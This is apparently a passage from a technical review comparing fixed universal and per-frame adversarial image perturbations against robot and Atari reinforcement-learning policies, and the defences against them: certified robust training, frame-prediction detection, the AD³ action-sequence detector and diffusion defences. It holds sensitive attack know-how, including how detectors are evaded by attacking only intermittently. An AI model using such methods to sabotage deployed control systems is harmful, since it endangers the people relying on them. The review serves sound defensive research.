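Robot policies that learn from cameras receive more varied images than Atari agents do, because objects lie in different places and at different angles and the robot's arm moves through the picture. Many of these policies learn by copying recorded demonstrations, which is called behaviour cloning. Three studies have compared a fixed perturbation with one that the attacker computes while the policy runs.

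Patil, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *How vulnerable is my policy?*, tested five kinds of policy in simulation, with an l∞ budget of 0.0625 on the 0 to 1 scale. In the easiest task, lifting a cube, a fixed pattern reduced the success rate of four policies from 100% to zero. The fifth, implicit behaviour cloning, fell from 95% to 64%, though random noise alone lowered it to 80%. In a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, success rates of 62% to 88% fell to between 8% and 14%. Elsewhere in the paper, however, implicit behaviour cloning still succeeds 63% of the time at this task under attack. The fixed pattern was often at least as damaging as the online attack, which used PGD with 40 steps per observation.

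One reason may be that a fixed pattern could keep pushing the arm the same way and carry it further off course. An attack that only tries to move each action as far as possible from the right one may push the arm left at one moment and right at the next, so the errors partly cancel. Korkmaz's fixed direction in JamesBond worked somewhat like a steady push, though nobody has tested this explanation on these robots.

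Online attacks did better than fixed patterns in *Diffusion Policy Attacker* (Chen, Xue and Chen, 2024), which attacked policies that generate movements by gradually removing noise from random ones. In the block-pushing task, an untargeted fixed pattern lowered the average score from 0.75 to 0.39, and online perturbations lowered it to 0.19. The gap was much wider for targeted attacks on cube lifting, where a policy trained on demonstrations from skilled operators succeeded 94% of the time under a fixed pattern but only 2% of the time under an online attack. On the hardest tasks, both kinds of attack reduced the success rate to zero or close to it.

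Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, used a real surgical robot on artificial tissue. It either removed a piece of foam, standing in for dead tissue (debridement), or inserted a needle (suturing). They tested three policies, ACT, Diffusion Policy and π₀, with ten trials for each combination. The table gives success rates under attacks meant to disrupt the task:

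| Task and policy | No attack | Random noise | Fixed pattern | PGD | PGD time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debridement, ACT | 90% | 90% | 60% | 0% | 0.08 s |
| Debridement, Diffusion Policy | 90% | 80% | 50% | 0% | 4.6 s |
| Debridement, π₀ | 70% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 3.1 s |
| Suturing, ACT | 60% | 50% | 10% | 0% | 0.10 s |
| Suturing, Diffusion Policy | 70% | 70% | 30% | 0% | 4.8 s |
| Suturing, π₀ | 50% | 50% | 20% | 0% | 3.2 s |

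With ten trials, a fall from nine successes to six could be chance, but PGD was at least as damaging as the fixed pattern in every row. PGD was also far slower, needing several seconds per image against the two larger policies, while adding the fixed pattern took 0.1 milliseconds. That speed matters here, though it hardly mattered in Atari, where FGSM was already fast enough. Nine students watching recordings noticed the PGD attack after 1.8 seconds on average, partly because the video visibly slowed down, and the fixed pattern after 6.3 seconds.

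Jin and colleagues also trained a small network beforehand to produce a new perturbation for each image in a single pass. Each pass took 4 to 20 milliseconds, and when used for disruption, the network reduced every policy's success rate to zero. Its perturbations imitate changes in lighting and have no hard limit per pixel, so this isn't a comparison at equal perturbation budgets. Like CIVA, the method does much of its computation in advance but still adapts to each frame.

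The robot results suggest that a fixed pattern can keep working when the camera's view varies a fair amount, though its effect differs greatly between tasks and policies. The results may also make fixed patterns look more effective than they are, because each trial is scored only as a success or a failure. A single missed grasp can fail a whole trial, whereas a Pong player that misses one ball loses one point of 21. An attack that works only part of the time may therefore be enough to make a robot fail but have little effect on a Pong game.

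The surgical robot's camera was fixed, so part of its view stayed the same, and the attacker fitted the pattern to demonstrations of the task being attacked. A pattern made for debridement worked poorly when Jin and colleagues used it on suturing.

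## Agents trained to resist, and detectors: do defences against per-frame attacks also stop universal ones?

Some defences against per-frame attacks also stop universal ones, up to a point. Tekgul and Marchal tested their universal patterns against two existing defences. An agent trained to keep its action under small perturbations held its full Pong score at 2.55 grey levels, while the same patterns made an ordinary DQN agent lose nearly every point. At twice that budget, the trained agent lost almost every point, but per-frame attacks also defeated it. The other defence, which checks each frame against a prediction, stopped the per-frame attack FGSM completely at every budget but had no effect on some universal patterns.

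### Training an agent to keep its action

Zhang and colleagues treat the attack as part of the game and call the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). In each true state s, an attacker picks a picture ν(s) from a set B(s) of allowed alternatives. The agent acts on ν(s), but the game continues from s. In the Atari experiments, B(s) contains every picture within a small l∞ distance ε of s.

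This attacker can be much stronger than a universal one. In a toy game with three states, the best ordinary policy earns a discounted return of 100. An attacker who can show the agent any state in place of any other can swap the first two, so the agent always takes the wrong action and earns nothing. A random policy earns 50 with or without the attack, because its actions don't depend on the state shown. One fixed pattern can't make this swap, because adding it twice would have to restore the original picture, which only a blank pattern does.

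For DQN, Zhang and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss. If a* is the action the agent chooses on the clean state s, the penalty is

max{ max over ŝ in B(s) of [max over a ≠ a* of Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c },

where c is a small positive constant. The expression in square brackets is the margin of a* with its sign reversed. Training therefore raises the smallest margin anywhere in the ball until it reaches c. In the earlier two-pixel example, state A has a margin of 0.2 that changes at rates (2, −1). Within a ball of radius 0.05 the margin never falls below 0.05, but within a ball of radius 0.1 it can reach −0.1.

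The smallest margin is hard to find. One version of the method searches for it with PGD, which may miss the worst perturbation. The other uses convex relaxation, which passes a range of possible values through the network, layer by layer, instead of a single image. This gives an upper limit on how much any other action's score could exceed that of a*. If that limit is zero or below for every other action, no perturbation in the ball can change the choice, and the action is certified.

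The limit always holds, but it can be loose. Suppose x lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and one unit computes x while another computes −x. Their sum is always zero, but tracking each unit's range separately only limits the sum to between −0.2 and 0.2. Zhang and colleagues use a tighter method than this, and training against the limit also helps tighten it.

They trained the agents for six million frames, gradually enlarging the ball to ε = 1/255, or one grey level. Training with convex relaxation took about 50 hours on one graphics card, compared with 15 for ordinary DQN. The table gives scores without an attack and under ten steps of PGD with the same ε. The first method is older and attacks the agent on half of the frames during training.

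| Game | Training on attacked frames | Penalty, PGD | Penalty, relaxation | Certified actions (relaxation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10 → −21 | 21 → 21 | 21 → 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 25 → 0 | 34 → 24 | 30 → 30 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,126 → 9 | 1,245 → 1,006 | 1,235 → 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 22,944 → 14 | 34,032 → 20,402 | 44,638 → 44,732 | 47.5% |

Training agents on attacked frames barely helped, much as retraining photograph classifiers on universal patterns had helped only a little. The penalty worked far better, though it somewhat lowered the agent's score in Freeway, where an ordinary agent scores 34. In RoadRunner the agent lost no points even though fewer than half of its actions were certified, so an uncertified action isn't necessarily vulnerable.

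### Why the guarantee covers universal patterns, and where it stops

If every action in an episode has a certificate for ε = 1/255, adding one pattern δ to every frame can't change the score, as long as δ changes no pixel by more than 1/255. The first perturbed state, s₁ + δ, lies in the ball around s₁, so the agent takes the same action as it would without δ. The game then moves to the same second state, s₂, where the same reasoning applies, and so on to the end of the episode. This holds however the attacker found δ, and even if δ varies from frame to frame within the same limit.

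The guarantee covers only the episodes that Zhang and colleagues checked, and they point out that nobody can check every possible start of a game. Even a few uncertified actions make it hard to guarantee a score, because each one may change how the game continues. With 16 uncertified decisions and two possible actions at each, there are 65,536 games to examine.

Their general theorem, which bounds the lost return using the change in action probabilities, doesn't fill this gap for DQN. DQN acts greedily, so its action probabilities either stay the same or change completely. If the action can change in even one state, the theorem with a discount factor of 0.99 allows a loss of up to 19,802 times the largest reward, although the discounted return can't exceed 100 times that reward.

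There is no guarantee outside the ball. Even Tekgul and Marchal's smallest test budget, 0.01, is about two and a half times the trained radius, so the agent's results there are experimental and have no certificate. Training with a larger ball is not an easy fix, because they found that higher values of ε in training led to poor performance.

### Comparing each frame with a prediction

The second defence, Visual Foresight, leaves the agent's network alone. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, start from the fact that a game's next screen is largely predictable. During play, the defence works as follows:

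1. A separate network predicts the current frame from the previous frames and the actions the agent took.
2. The agent computes its action probabilities twice, once with the frame it received and once with the predicted one.
3. If the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities exceeds a threshold, the defence raises an alarm.
4. After an alarm, the agent acts on the predicted frame.

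The earlier frames may carry perturbations too. Lin and colleagues expect these to do little harm, because the attacker designed them to fool the agent and not the predictor. They trained a predictor on a million frames for each of five Atari games and tested it against FGSM and two slower per-frame attacks, all with a budget of 0.003, less than one grey level. The defence detected attacks better than three methods borrowed from image classification, and agents kept playing well even when the attacker perturbed a large share of the frames. In the tests, the attacker didn't know about the defence.

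A universal pattern may be harder to detect this way than an FGSM perturbation. An FGSM perturbation changes at every step, so the predictor has nothing consistent to copy. A universal pattern sits in the same place in every earlier frame, just like the background, so a predictor that has learned to copy the background may copy the pattern too. The agent would then choose the same wrong action from both the received and the predicted frame, and the detector would miss the attack.

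### Both defences under universal attack

Tekgul and Marchal downloaded Zhang and colleagues' robust agents and implemented Visual Foresight themselves for their own DQN agents. The table gives average scores over ten episodes. Without a defence, the DQN agents lost almost their entire score at all three budgets.

| Game and ε | Defence | No attack | FGSM | OSFW | OSFW(U) | UAP-S | UAP-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
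| Pong, 0.01 | Robust agent | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| | Visual Foresight | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.7 | −21.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Pong, 0.02 | Robust agent | 21.0 | −14.6 | −20.5 | −21.0 | −20.6 | −20.6 |
| | Visual Foresight | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.7 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 5.3 |
| Pong, 0.05 | Robust agent | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.6 | −20.6 |
| | Visual Foresight | 21.0 | 21.0 | −20.0 | −21.0 | 7.6 | −14.1 |
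| Freeway, 0.01 | Robust agent | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| | Visual Foresight | 32.0 | 32.6 | 24.1 | 20.9 | 22.9 | 25.8 |
| Freeway, 0.02 | Robust agent | 30.0 | 29.8 | 29.9 | 30.0 | 29.4 | 29.4 |
| | Visual Foresight | 32.0 | 32.6 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 24.0 | 25.6 |
| Freeway, 0.05 | Robust agent | 30.0 | 21.1 | 20.9 | 21.1 | 21.1 | 21.1 |
| | Visual Foresight | 32.0 | 32.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 29.0 | 23.9 |

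The perturbation budget affects the robust agent far more than the kind of attack does. At 0.01, no attack lowered its score. In Pong at 0.02, it lost to every attack, though FGSM did somewhat less damage than the precomputed patterns. The robust agents see a single frame instead of four, so UAP-S and UAP-O are the same attack and give identical scores. The single-frame input is unlikely to explain their robustness, because Zhang and colleagues' ordinary DQN agents also saw single frames and lost every point to PGD with a budget of one grey level.

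In Freeway at 0.05, all five attacks left the robust agent with about 21 points. Such similar scores suggest that it behaved the same way under each attack, perhaps walking straight ahead regardless of traffic. If so, the attacks may have changed its actions as much as they did in Pong, but repeating one action lowers the score less in Freeway.

Visual Foresight shows the opposite pattern. With this defence, FGSM did not lower the agent's score even at the largest budget, but OSFW(U) made the agent lose every point in Pong at the smallest. Against UAP-S and UAP-O at a budget of 0.01, the agent's final Pong scores were 0.7 and 0.4, or roughly even games, so the defence recovered about half of the 42-point range.

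Tekgul and Marchal nevertheless write that Visual Foresight is effective against UAP-S because it can recover the agent's return. Their Pong scores don't support this. The agent never scored above 9.4, compared with its usual 21, and at 0.01 it scored almost the same against UAP-S as against UAP-O, even though they call the defence not very effective against UAP-O. The claim fits Freeway at 0.05 better, where the agent reached 29. They also report that the defended agent lost none of its ten Pong games to UAP-S at 0.01. An agent that wins every completed game must average at least one point, so either some games stopped early or the two results come from different runs.

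They attribute the weak results to the accuracy of the frame predictor and the choice of threshold. The copied-pattern explanation fits OSFW and OSFW(U), which give the predictor a strong pattern to reproduce by changing nearly every pixel by the full budget. It fits UAP-S less well, because that attack did less harm at 0.05 than at 0.01. Looking at the predicted frames would show whether they contain the pattern. Another weakness is that the defence predicts only the newest of the four observations, so even a perfectly clean prediction leaves the pattern in the other three.

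### Watching the order of the actions

Tekgul and Marchal's own detector ignores the picture. They noticed that an agent's actions follow one another in much the same way from episode to episode, and that attacks disturb this order. Their Action Distribution Divergence Detector, AD³, works in three stages:

1. The agent plays 12 episodes in safety. The detector records how often each action follows each other action, which gives a table of conditional probabilities.
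2. The agent plays another 24 safe episodes. The detector measures how far each episode's table strays from the learned one, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and sets a threshold at or near the top of these values.
3. In real play, the detector updates the current episode's table at every step. After a starting period, it raises an alarm if the divergence stays above the threshold for most of a set window.

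For example, suppose an undisturbed agent follows "up" with "up" 80% of the time and with "down" 20% of the time. If an attack makes both equally likely, the divergence of the new probabilities from the old is 0.22. If an attack makes the agent repeat "up" 99% of the time, the divergence is 0.18. The detector can therefore detect attacks that make the agent's actions more random as well as attacks that make it repeat a single action, as some universal patterns do.

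The starting period is necessary because a table built from few actions is unreliable. If the agent has pressed "up" only once, followed by "down", the current table shows a 100% chance of "down" after "up". The divergence is then 1.61, far higher than in either attack, even though no attack is taking place.

Tekgul and Marchal tested AD³ at ε = 0.01 against five attacks on DQN, A2C and PPO agents. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of attacked episodes that raised an alarm.

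| Game | Precision | Recall | Weakest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1.0 throughout | 1.0 throughout | none |
| Freeway | 1.0 throughout | 1.0 in 12 of 15 cases | OSFW on PPO: recall 0.5 |
| Breakout | 0.7 to 1.0 in all but one reported case | 0.8 to 1.0 in all but one reported case | OSFW(U) on DQN: 0.2 for both |

In Breakout, a successful attack ends the game so quickly that the detector has few steps to monitor. Some attacked episodes lasted only 112 steps, and the starting period and window together take up 100 of them. The 60-step starting period, shortened from 400 in Pong, is too short for the table to settle before monitoring begins, which causes false alarms in clean games. The detector's precision was 0.7, so three in ten of its alarms were false.

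Attacks in Freeway are hard to detect for a different reason. In some episodes, they changed so few of the agent's actions that the order of actions barely changed. Some of the missed attacks did limited damage, such as OSFW(U) against PPO, but FGSM against DQN brought the score to zero, and AD³ missed it in two of ten episodes.

UAP-S and UAP-O were no harder to detect than FGSM overall. Across both attacks, AD³ missed only two attacked episodes, both of UAP-S in Breakout. This makes sense because AD³ monitors the agent's actions, so it doesn't matter whether the perturbation changes from frame to frame. The results may somewhat overstate AD³'s performance, though, because Tekgul and Marchal tuned its settings separately for each game and agent to get the best combination of precision and recall. They claim in their abstract that AD³ detects all known perturbations against such agents, but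 the Breakout result for OSFW(U) contradicts this.

AD³ also assumes that the attack runs throughout the episode. An attacker who knows about AD³ can add the pattern only occasionally, so most of the action sequence stays normal. Tekgul and Marchal reply that a less frequent attack is also less effective. That depends on the timing, since a per-frame attack limited to the most critical quarter of the steps did as much damage as a constant one. But having to time the attack makes a stored pattern less convenient to use.

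### What to do after an alarm

AD³ can detect that something is wrong, but it can't correct the agent's choice of action. The agent still sees the perturbed screen and still chooses the wrong action. In Pong, AD³ has a starting period of 400 steps and a window of 200, so at fifteen decisions a second, about 40 seconds may pass before it raises an alarm. The agent loses points in the meantime.

Tekgul and Marchal suggest stopping the game when the detector raises an alarm, so that the agent avoids a defeat. In their Pong test, they count a game as lost only if the opponent reaches 21 points first and no alarm has been raised. By this measure, the agent with AD³ lost no games against any of the five attacks at either 0.01 or 0.02, while the robust agent lost 90% to 100% of its games at 0.02. However, the agent with AD³ abandoned these games rather than winning them, so an attacker who only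 wants to keep it from playing still succeeds.

Stopping the game makes less sense in Freeway or Breakout, where the agent only gives up points it could have scored, and stopping could be dangerous for a moving robot. Tekgul and Marchal propose combining detection with a defence that preserves the agent's performance. For example, a robust agent could handle small perturbations, and the detector could stop the game when a larger one begins to change the agent's behaviour.

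### Newer defences, mostly tested on per-frame attacks

Later robust agents were designed to withstand larger perturbations. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them in Pong and Freeway. WocaR-DQN estimates the worst return an attack could cause and trains the agent to raise it. CAR-DQN trains the Q-values to limit their largest error instead of an average one. DMBP and DP-DQN use diffusion models, networks that learn to turn noisy pictures into clean ones, to try to recover the true screen from the perturbed one before the agent acts. DP-DQN combines this with an agent trained to be cautious.

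The results for DP-DQN in Freeway include the deviation rate, which is the share of steps on which the attack changed the agent's action. This is the fooling rate measured during play.

| Attack | Actions changed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 1/255 | 3.5% | 30.0 |
| PGD, ε = 15/255 | 3.2% | 29.0 |
| PA-AD, ε = 15/255 | 10.3% | 29.0 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | 26.9% | 27.2 |
| Shift by one pixel | 22.1% | 26.8 |
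| SHIFT-O | 22.8% | 21.8 |
| SHIFT-I | 51.4% | 10.6 |

DP-DQN lost almost no points under a budget of 15/255 (about 0.059), which is larger than the budget that lowered the score of Zhang and colleagues' robust agent by nine points. The rotation changed more than a quarter of the actions and lowered the score by about three points, while SHIFT-O changed slightly fewer actions and lowered it by eight.

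SHIFT-O and SHIFT-I are Sun and colleagues' own attacks. At each step, they use a diffusion model to generate a believable new screen that steers the agent towards a bad action. SHIFT-O starts from the true history of the game and might, for example, remove an oncoming car. SHIFT-I continues from the false screens it has already shown, so the agent sees an imaginary game. Neither attack limits how much each pixel can change. When they attacked every step in Pong, both reduced the scores of all the robustly trained agents to −20.8 or below. DMBP did best, scoring −14.0 against SHIFT-O.

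None of the attacks in this comparison adds one fixed pattern to every frame, not even the rotation and the shift. DP-DQN's resistance to PGD is encouraging, since PGD could in principle have chosen any fixed pattern of the same size. But it does not guarantee resistance to universal attacks, because PGD may miss the best perturbation and both diffusion defences also use earlier frames. Visual Foresight also used earlier frames, and its perfect record against FGSM was a poor guide to its performance against OSFW(U). However, a model that has learned what clean screens look like may remove a pattern that a frame predictor would copy. Running OSFW(U) and UAP-O against DP-DQN would test whether it resists universal attacks too.

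Robustness also seems to depend on the perturbation sizes an agent meets in training. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a simulated running robot against attacks of one fixed strength. Each agent mainly resisted attacks of that strength and did worse against weaker and stronger ones. Drawing the strength at random helped, but adjusting it to the situation, so that the agent could always still earn part of the reward, worked best. These were per-state attacks on a robot, but the narrow specialisation resembles the robust Pong agent's collapse between 0.01 and 0.02.

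More recent work on penalties like Zhang and colleagues' includes *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) addresses the gap between certified actions and certified performance. A lower bound that holds for every perturbation of a given size also covers universal patterns of that size, so an agent with such a bound doesn't need to be tested against them separately, while an agent that has only withstood a list of per-frame attacks does.
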